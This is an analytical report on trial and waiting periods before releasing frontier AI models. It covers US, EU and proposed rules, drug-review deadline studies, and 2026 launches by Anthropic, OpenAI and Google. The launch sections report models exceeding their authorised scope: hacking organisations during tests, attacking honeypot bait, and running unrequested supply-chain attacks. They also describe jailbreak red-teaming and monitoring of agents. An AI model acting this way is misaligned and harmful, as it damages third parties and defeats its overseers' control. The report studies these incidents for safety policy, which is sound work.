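Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he argues that a company can draw its rivals towards safer practices instead of just losing ground to them. Anthropic instructs recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, delaying a release sets a company back less than the length of the delay suggests. That depends on rivals following the company's example, and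 his evidence comes from Anthropic's hiring.

Investors did not seem to think the delay would ruin the company, since its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading is weak evidence of how well it will be competing a year later. Safety campaigners had been asking for much more than a delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that over 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters earlier that month to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable successors. The size of the concession is also hard to judge because, as Tech Trenches objected, outsiders haven't seen the original schedule, and the company may not have planned to release the model during those six weeks anyway.

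Anthropic postponed training, although the headline of Nolan's article refers to a release. A trial before release is different because the developer can continue to use the finished system internally and train the next one, so a ninety-day trial need not shorten its technical lead by ninety days. The developer does lose revenue that could pay for computing power, and customers may sign with a rival and stay there.

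A rival's release also changes who loses from a delay. Once the public can use a similar system, people lose less by waiting for this one, but the developer loses more because its customers can switch to the rival. If the developer sets c by its own losses, it will want to end the trial just when the public least needs the new system. Someone outside the company should therefore estimate c before the trial begins.

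## Fixed periods set by law or policy

A government can take part of this decision away from the developer by setting a minimum or maximum period in advance. It can set a minimum to guard against a developer rushing the release. It can also limit how long a review or trial lasts, to guard against a reviewer who never finishes or a company that calls its product a test for years.

By the end of 2026 there were two official periods, one company's own rule and one proposal for a law.

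| Period | Kind | What starts the clock | What it restrains | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days, under the US executive order of June 2026 | Maximum, voluntary | Unclear. The order counts back from the planned release to selected partners | Release to those partners, and staff access during the review | The developer can release the model to the partners. Nobody has published what happens if the review is unfinished |
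| Six months, plus six more, under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act | Maximum, binding | The start of testing, once the authorities have approved a plan | Testing on real people before the system goes on sale | Testing stops. Permission to sell depends on separate requirements |
| 60 to 90 days, proposed by Dario Amodei | Minimum, binding if it became law | The arrival of a new frontier model | Using the model to build more capable ones | That use can begin, unless an agency extends the wait |
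| 14 days, adopted by Anthropic | Minimum, voluntary | The end of the model's training | The same | That use can begin |

### Thirty days in the United States

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

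The trusted partners are a limited group of users, so the trial can begin when the government's 30 days end. A developer that used all 30 days and then ran a three-month trial would release its system to the public after about four months.

The review period shrank to 30 days during drafting. In May, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access* (2026) described a draft in which developers would share models at least 90 days before public release. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) instead gives 90 days as the draft's maximum. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and one of the firm's directors called the cut to 30 a minor win for the technology industry.

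None of these accounts ties 14, 30 or 90 days to an amount of testing. Suppose the government has 50 testers who each run 100 sessions a day. If they see no failures, they could rule out failure rates above 1 in 23,000 after 14 days, 1 in 50,000 after 30 days, and 1 in 150,000 after 90 days. These limits are all far too loose to be of much use in judging rare faults in public use. The testers can do more good by finding out what the model can do, and how long that takes depends on their skill and tools.

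The agencies finished the framework in August, but the government has kept it private. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended White House briefings. They told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). During the 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it.

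These limits protect the model from theft but reduce what the developer can learn. If staff would normally have spent the month using the model for real work, the developer loses that evidence and gets the government testers' findings instead. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to the release version as possible, which makes the findings more likely to apply to the product.

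The rules for ending the period matter as much as its length. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, cites the two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as evidence that nobody has settled when the period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. She proposes a maximum period with release as the default. Reviewers would have to give written reasons and choose from a fixed list of outcomes, including permission to proceed, a limited delay for more evidence or a restriction under a named law.

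The review may also not be entirely voluntary. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. De Mooy notes that in the weeks after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement "de facto licensing". A company that hasn't seen the framework can't easily judge whether he is right or plan for the review.

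### Six months in the European Union

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers companies testing certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. Examples include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The company sends a testing plan to a national authority, and if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can usually treat the plan as approved. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

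Testing can last only as long as its purpose requires, and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months if it first notifies the authority and explains why it needs the time.

This limit makes sense if the worry is that a company will keep using an unapproved system and calling it a test. It doesn't require short trials to be longer. Both the three-month plan and the critic's year would fit within it, although the year would use all the time allowed.

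Most general-purpose chatbots fall outside Article 60, but its rule on extensions would be useful in other trials. Halfway through the year, the critic would have to say what another six months could show that the first six had not. Looking for faults that depend on the number of sessions would be a poor reason to extend the trial, since the developer could recruit more users instead. Studying whether users become dependent on the chatbot would be a better reason, provided that the trial had a comparison group.

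### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. One includes a waiting period before developers could use a new model to build its successors, though it would not stop them from selling the model. The other four concern risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and the overall pace of frontier development.

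He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which build better ones still. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the wait limits how many generations of models a company can build in a year. Even if a model could build a better one instantly, a 14-day wait before each model could start on the next would still allow 26 generations a year, while 60 days would allow six and 90 days only four.

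A 14-day wait slows development little if a generation takes four months to build, especially since the previous model can continue the research in the meantime. The wait slows development more as generations take less time to build, which is when people have the least chance to check what they have built.

Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait. A Reuters report carried by Global News contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next. Two weeks is enough time for thousands of short tests but too short to watch the model complete a six-week project, and work on a new AI system can easily last that long.

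Much of the reasoning applies to release as well. Amodei wants people to study a new model before it does something they would struggle to undo. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successor, and withdrawing the first model might not remove the fault. The effects of wide release can also be hard to undo, for example if the system helps somebody build a weapon.

Selling the model to any customer from the first day could also defeat the purpose of the wait, because a rival AI company could use it in its own research while the developer is still waiting. A law would therefore have to bind customers too, or keep the model off general sale until the wait ended. Binding customers would restrict the public much less, because people could still use the model for everything except building stronger AI. This is a reason to accept a longer wait for research than for release.

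### What a date does well and badly

Outsiders can check a fixed period before release without the developer's data, because they need only the dates when the trial began and when the public got access. To check a wait before the model is used for research, they would also need internal logs, since the developer's staff could start using it without anyone outside knowing.

A fixed period also helps a company resist commercial pressure, particularly when the law imposes it on everyone. Anthropic is waiting alone, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The person who proposed 60 to 90 days is starting with 14 days when his company acts by itself, so a voluntary rule will probably produce shorter waits than its supporters think wise. Under a law, a company would lose much less ground by waiting, at least to rivals in the same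 country.

A fixed release date also lets a hospital schedule its software updates for the month before a model for finding security flaws becomes public. If release depends on a test that the developer might pass in April or September, the hospital has to guess when to schedule them.

The main weakness of a fixed period is that it applies equally to systems with very different risks. In the earlier cost model, suppose again that a critical fault would do as much harm as 100 months of delay, and that testers find it at a rate of 0.3 a month. The best trial then lasts about 18 days for a system with a 4% chance of containing such a fault, and about nine months for one with a 50% chance.

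A 90-day trial is too long for the low-risk system and too short for the high-risk one. Compared with the ideal trial, it adds a loss equivalent to 0.7 months for the low-risk system and 11 months for the high-risk system. If one rule must cover both kinds of system and they are equally common, the best period is about seven months, which falls between 90 days and the critic's year.

A developer could also comply fully with the rule by locking the model in a vault for ninety days.

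A fixed period can become the norm even if it was meant only as a maximum or minimum. The US order allows up to 30 days for a review, but Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider allowing for the full 30 days in their release timetables. Once a company has announced a launch date based on a 30-day review, finishing early brings it little benefit, and a reviewer who asks for more time disrupts the launch. A minimum can have a similar effect, because a developer that has waited the required 14 days can tell its critics that it followed the rule, even if its own staff wanted 60.

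### Deadlines for approving drugs

The best evidence about how deadlines affect safety decisions comes from medicine. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA, the American drug regulator, to charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for finishing reviews.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) found that FDA approvals had bunched in the weeks just before the review deadlines. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety withdrawals and more new boxed warnings than drugs it approved at other times. Manufacturers also more often stopped selling one or more forms of these drugs.

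FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and his co-authors stood by their conclusion. Such disputes matter because safety withdrawals are so rare that moving one or two drugs from one group to the other can change the result. Downing and colleagues provide a valuable separate check because they found a similar result using a later set of drugs and a broader measure of safety problems.

Neither study proves that haste caused the problems. Reviewers take longer over difficult drugs, so those drugs are more likely to reach the deadline, and they might have had more problems even without a rush. The lower rate of safety events among quickly approved drugs fits this explanation. But if difficult cases are more likely to reach the deadline, they are also the cases that would benefit most from a few more weeks of review.

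The FDA comparison is mainly an argument against maximum periods, such as the 30-day US review. FDA reviewers can meet their deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more data, yet approvals cluster just before it. If release were the default, as De Mooy proposes, people reviewing AI models would be under more pressure, because an unfinished review would automatically end in release. Her list of outcomes includes a limited delay for more evidence, but that would help only if reviewers could choose it without proving that the model was dangerous, since in a difficult case they may not know yet.

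The drug studies provide much less evidence about a minimum such as Amodei's, because a minimum gives nobody a reason to decide early. But it does create a deadline if the developer announces a launch for the day it ends.

### A minimum that someone can extend

A rule can set a minimum period, add conditions about evidence, and let a qualified body extend the wait. Amodei's proposal does part of this, since an agency could extend the initial 60 to 90 days.

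The earlier example with two kinds of system suggests how much the power to extend a trial is worth. The table gives the expected loss in months of delay, and the average assumes the two kinds are equally common.

| Rule | System with a 4% chance of a critical fault | System with a 50% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days for both | 4.6 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Seven months for both | 7.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 |
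| 90 days, extended to nine months for the high-risk system | 4.6 | 12.4 | 8.5 |

The third rule works best, but only if the reviewers can tell high-risk systems from low-risk ones. If they mistook more than about a third of the high-risk systems for low-risk, a flat seven months for everyone would be better. Giving the power to an agency without enough technical staff could therefore be worse than setting a long period and having no agency.

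Reviewers should usually extend the wait in doubtful cases. On these figures, holding the low-risk system for nine months loses 4.6 months, while releasing the high-risk one after ninety days loses 11 months. The case for waiting would be weaker if critical faults did less harm or if high-risk systems were rare.

Giving an agency this power also has dangers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. He also fears that large developers will write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. These are good reasons to limit an agency's discretion, but someone still has to judge the evidence. De Mooy would let developers appeal to another authority, and would publish yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it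 decided. If the agency extended every review of models from a large company's smaller rivals, those figures might help to expose it.

An auditor hired by the developer is a weaker choice to decide when a trial ends, because an auditor who extends a client's trial by three months may lose the client. American officials and six technology companies met on 3 December to discuss carrying out the voluntary AI accord that the companies had signed. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the end of January 2027. These auditors could supply useful evidence, but somebody else should make the final decision.

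Anthropic's postponement of its next training run has a minimum length with a condition attached. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Global News reports that the company has used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is evidence of a lot of work, but outsiders can't tell from it how many serious problems remain.

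For the developer with the three-month plan, a combined rule could start a 90-day trial when reviewers receive the version intended for release, the safety case and the conditions of the release gate. This would remove the incentive to announce a trial early and send that version in week eleven. After 90 days, the developer could widen access if it had met the conditions and the reviewers had not objected. Otherwise, the reviewers could extend the trial by 30 days at a time if they named the missing evidence and explained how they would get it in the extra time.

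The rule would also need a limit on extensions, or the reviewers could postpone a decision forever. After nine months, for example, they might have to approve the release, approve it without certain permissions, or refuse it and give reasons the developer could challenge. If they still lacked evidence that more time could not supply, such as proof that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, they would have to withhold those permissions or refuse the release.

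## How recent launches ended their trials

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limited access to powerful new models in 2026 before releasing them more widely. The longest of the four limited stages below lasted 63 days, two lasted 13 days, and one began to widen within a day.

| Model | Limited access in 2026 | Participants | Reason given for widening | What came out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
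| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Claude Fable 5 | 7 April to 9 June | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more, mainly cyber defenders and providers of critical software | New safeguards were strong enough for general use | A US government order took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June to 9 July | Companies whose names OpenAI had shared with the US government. Number unknown | Unknown | In a later test with its safeguards off, Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time |
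| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September, widening within a day | Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. Number unknown | Safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough | British government testers reported unrequested attacks in a simulation |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September to 13 October | Vetted cyber defenders and governments. Number unknown | Unknown, though Google had planned to strengthen the safeguards first | Unknown |

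### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic at first kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April the company gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, and it later added about 150 more. Anthropic said at the start that it hoped to offer similar capabilities to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. It gave no number or test for meeting this condition, but it did state the condition in advance.

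Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days later. The Glasswing partners had been using a different model, Mythos Preview. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave the partners that same day as an upgrade. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Some customers had tried Fable 5 before its release, but Anthropic did not say for how long. Under the strict rule for retrained models, the partners' 63 days would not count towards Fable 5's release gate.

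More partner sessions could not have shown whether the new safeguards would withstand attacks, which was the main question. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect misuse. When they flag a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The partners had little reason to attack these classifiers, so Anthropic relied on people who deliberately attacked them.

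External testing of Fable 5 had mostly good results. A bug bounty, which rewards people for finding faults, produced no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests) in over 1,000 hours of testing. Another group sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window.

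The bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about one per 333 hours of effort. If 1,000 people each spent an hour a day attacking the system after release, up to 3 a day could still succeed. This estimate assumes that all attackers are equally skilled, but the British result suggests that the best ones need less time than most.

Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it can detect one before people use it at scale, and it now keeps records of all traffic with these models for 30 days, partly for that purpose. It also set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking. They are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes by harmless requests, and most questions about biology and chemistry go to the weaker model.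 Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Biologists got worse answers as a result of the early release, but most other users got the full model sooner than if Anthropic had waited for more precise classifiers.

Anthropic waited longer than 63 days. Tech Trenches quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the outside trial made up only about half of the delay.

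Soon after the launch, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a directive from the US Commerce Department. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the department cited national security and used export controls to cut off foreign access. Anthropic disputed the order, and the shutdown lasted nineteen days by De Mooy's count. OpenAI had withdrawn its GPT-4o update because of a fault, but Roytburg and Nolan mention no particular fault behind this order, so a longer Project Glasswing might not have prevented it. Anthropic had decided on its own that its safeguards were good enough, and the government could overrule that decision after customers had begun to rely on the model.

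More serious news came on 30 July. Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency reported that the models included Mythos 5 and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. If each break-in came from a separate run, there was about one per 47,000 runs. Some of the run records already existed while Project Glasswing was under way, so searching them earlier might have done more good than another month of partner use.

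### GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, made by OpenAI, was the first model that the US government asked an American AI company to restrict before launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, made the request. Officials thought Sol and Mythos had similar capabilities, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved Sol.

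The testing framework called for in the June executive order did not exist yet, so OpenAI and the government improvised. OpenAI shared the names of customers it wanted to include, and officials gave feedback. The preview began on 26 June with a small group, and OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week. The company called the arrangement voluntary and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Approving a list of customers may keep a model away from criminals, but it provides no evidence about how the model behaves.

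OpenAI's evidence about behaviour came from its own tests. Roytburg and Nolan report that the company had used 700,000 GPU-hours to attack its own system, and that people would test it for two more weeks before launch. (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models.) That would take 29 days on a thousand GPUs but only three on 10,000, so the length of an automated test in days is a poor measure of how much testing was done. In tests with the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold.

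The wide release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. This fits both the plan for two weeks of human testing and Sam Altman's comment to employees before the preview that he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later". The dates alone are not enough to tell whether the trial ended because the tests went well, because the government was satisfied or because the planned time was up.

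After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built tests with honeypots, bait targets that a model should leave alone. It gave each model a very hard hacking task and checked whether the model attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. On 1 September, 54 days after Sol's release, OpenAI reported that Sol attacked the bait in 56% of these tests when run without its production safeguards. The result is worrying, but it does not describe normal use, since Sol had been told to develop exploits and had no safeguards.

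Finding something this common doesn't require a long trial, since five such tests would have had a 98% chance of revealing it. Customers in the preview were unlikely to find it, however long they had, because they used Sol with its safeguards on and had no reason to set a trap for it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI did almost all its waiting before it launched GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions.

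On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations two days later, with paying customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days". Access began to widen within a day, and only the most advanced cybersecurity work remained limited to a small group of testers. A limited stage this short can reveal an overloaded server but very little about rare faults, so the case for release rested on the earlier tests.

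OpenAI tested each model by trying to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past Astra, which left the classifiers and account checks to stop it. In the honeypot tests, Astra never went after the bait. When an automated reviewer blocked one of its actions, it never tried to get around the block. OpenAI's announcement didn't give the number of tests for these last two results, so readers could not calculate an upper bound on how often Astra might do either.

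Behaving better than Sol is also a low standard for this release. Sol had not reached the Critical threshold, and a model that can break into well-defended systems without help needs to misbehave much less often than one that cannot. As a further safeguard, OpenAI uses significant computing power to monitor all outside use in which Astra can operate tools. But the company had found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, so the monitoring may catch less than it would have with Sol.

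Independent results came 25 days after the launch and suggested the opposite. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a simulation, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the task.

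OpenAI had concluded that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may follow one kind of restriction and break another. But a developer should not generalise from its own tests to every kind of restriction. The results were also about a pre-release version. If OpenAI had kept Astra with the first organisations for a month, customers could have read the British findings before deciding whether to use it. It is unclear whether OpenAI already knew of the findings when it launched Astra.

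### Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September without setting a date for wider access. The first users came through its Fairwind Program, which vets organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that members could give access only to approved teams and could not share or resell that access. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary review. Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google planned to expand access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough.

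Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Google's chief AI architect announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). People using Gemini for free still had to wait. A companion post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), covered the company's approach to safety.

News coverage of the wider release leaves it unclear what had changed since September. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Argon increased the code that AI agents submitted inside Google by more than 35%, while rollbacks fell by nearly a third. This is encouraging evidence about the quality of Argon's work, but it has little bearing on the risk of criminal misuse, which was the reason for restricting the model.

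Thirteen days is also too short to observe much ordinary use. The 10,000 users in the worked example would run 2.6 million sessions, and if none failed, the developer could rule out failure rates above about 1 in 870,000. At 2 billion sessions a day, a rate of 1 in 870,000 would still mean about 2,300 failures a day. Thirteen days may have been enough to test the safeguards if many skilled attackers took part, but Fairwind's members were mostly defenders.

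Google had commercial reasons to hurry. It opened Argon at introductory prices that would double after 30 November. At those prices, Argon cost 60% as much per task as Astra and matched it on an index that combines several benchmarks, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. This doesn't show that competition set the date, since Google may also have finished strengthening the safeguards.

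It is unknown whether serious faults have surfaced since, and a few weeks without reports would be weak evidence that there are none. KTVU reports that Google disclosed on 18 September, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. If Google found a fault in October and took about as long to disclose it, the public would learn of it in February 2027.

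### Releases that stayed on hold

OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The model's poor results in internal tests were enough to stop it before any wide release. OpenAI holds reviews between stages so that it can make decisions like this.

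A company with other models to sell can hold one back much more easily than a start-up whose only product has failed the same tests. In this case, customers had already been using GPT-6 Astra for more than three weeks, and Schenck lists GPT-6.1 Sol among the launches of the preceding few days.

Anthropic's pause, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is harder to assess because outsiders do not know which models it covers. Scripps News describes a pause on the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports more narrowly that Anthropic had put off releasing some of its frontier models until it could detect and prevent misuse to a higher standard. The narrower description fits the company's behaviour better, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

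Anthropic had given a similar reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April. It judged its safeguards good enough for Fable 5 in June but not for some newer models by November, presumably because those models were more capable or its standard had risen. Developers therefore cannot assume that safeguards good enough for one release will be good enough for the next.

The pause is separate from the delay to Anthropic's next training run. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers keep access to the company's current models during the training delay. With Project Glasswing, the public knew which model Anthropic was holding back and when the hold began. When the models are unnamed, nobody outside the company can measure how long a hold lasts or check that it ends for the reason Anthropic gave.

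### How long outside testers had

Outside specialists often test a model before its launch, and the time they get has varied from months to days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. The list may contain errors because miclchen compiled it with an AI model and checked only some of the entries. The table gives a selection.

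| Model | Launch | Outside testers | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Experts whom OpenAI recruited from August 2022 | Recruitment began about seven months before launch |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Expert attackers | About two and a half months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
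| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

The reported times fell from seven months to a few days partly because they cover different things. GPT-4's seven months include recruiting experts, who explored the model and gave general feedback while OpenAI was still changing it. The later figures mostly cover a single group running planned tests on a nearly finished version. The times also haven't fallen steadily, since METR had longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier.

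Even so, most of the recent periods are short by a standard that the EU has endorsed. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before launch, which just meets that figure, although its active work took three weeks. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the 20 days. The 30-day maximum in the US executive order would allow about 21 business days if the government used all of it.

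A short access period can prevent testers from reaching any conclusion. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time. An extra month is valuable for this kind of work because adding testers can't always speed up the design of a new experiment, which may depend on what the previous one found.

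Developers have disclosed less about the launches that followed. Anthropic did not say how long the UK AI Security Institute's initial testing window with Fable 5 lasted. The testers were making progress against the model's safeguards, which was a good reason to let them finish before the release. A developer could make it a rule to extend outside testers' access for a limited time whenever they report that they are close to a serious result.

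### Whether longer trials found more

Fable 5's launch comes closest to being based on evidence, since Anthropic stated a condition for release in April and reported tests of it in June, although Anthropic itself judged whether the condition was met. Government approval determined who could join the Sol preview and may have determined when it ended. OpenAI had gathered its evidence on Astra before the limited stage began, so almost nothing remained to be decided during that stage. Google set a condition for releasing Argon, but it is unclear whether test results or the market determined the release date.

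Competition may have shortened all four stages. Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra launched. However, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month, so competition did not always determine the outcome.

The worst problems came to light because people looked for them. OpenAI set traps for Sol, Anthropic searched 141,000 old runs, and the UK AI Security Institute built a simulation for Astra. More weeks of ordinary customer use would probably not have revealed these problems. The best evidence that a longer trial can help is Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6, where a shortage of time stopped the work.

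These cases are too few and too different to support a causal claim about trial length. Even if later problems had fallen steadily from the shortest trial to the longest, four launches would show that pattern by chance one time in 12, since two of the trials were equally long and could come in either order. Developers also tend to keep the models they consider most dangerous restricted the longest, and outsiders examine those models most closely. Long trials could therefore coincide with more reported faults even if they had prevented many others.

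A fair comparison would require the number of sessions in each trial, the faults participants found, and the faults that appeared in a fixed period after release. Even the number of participants is unknown for three of the four launches.
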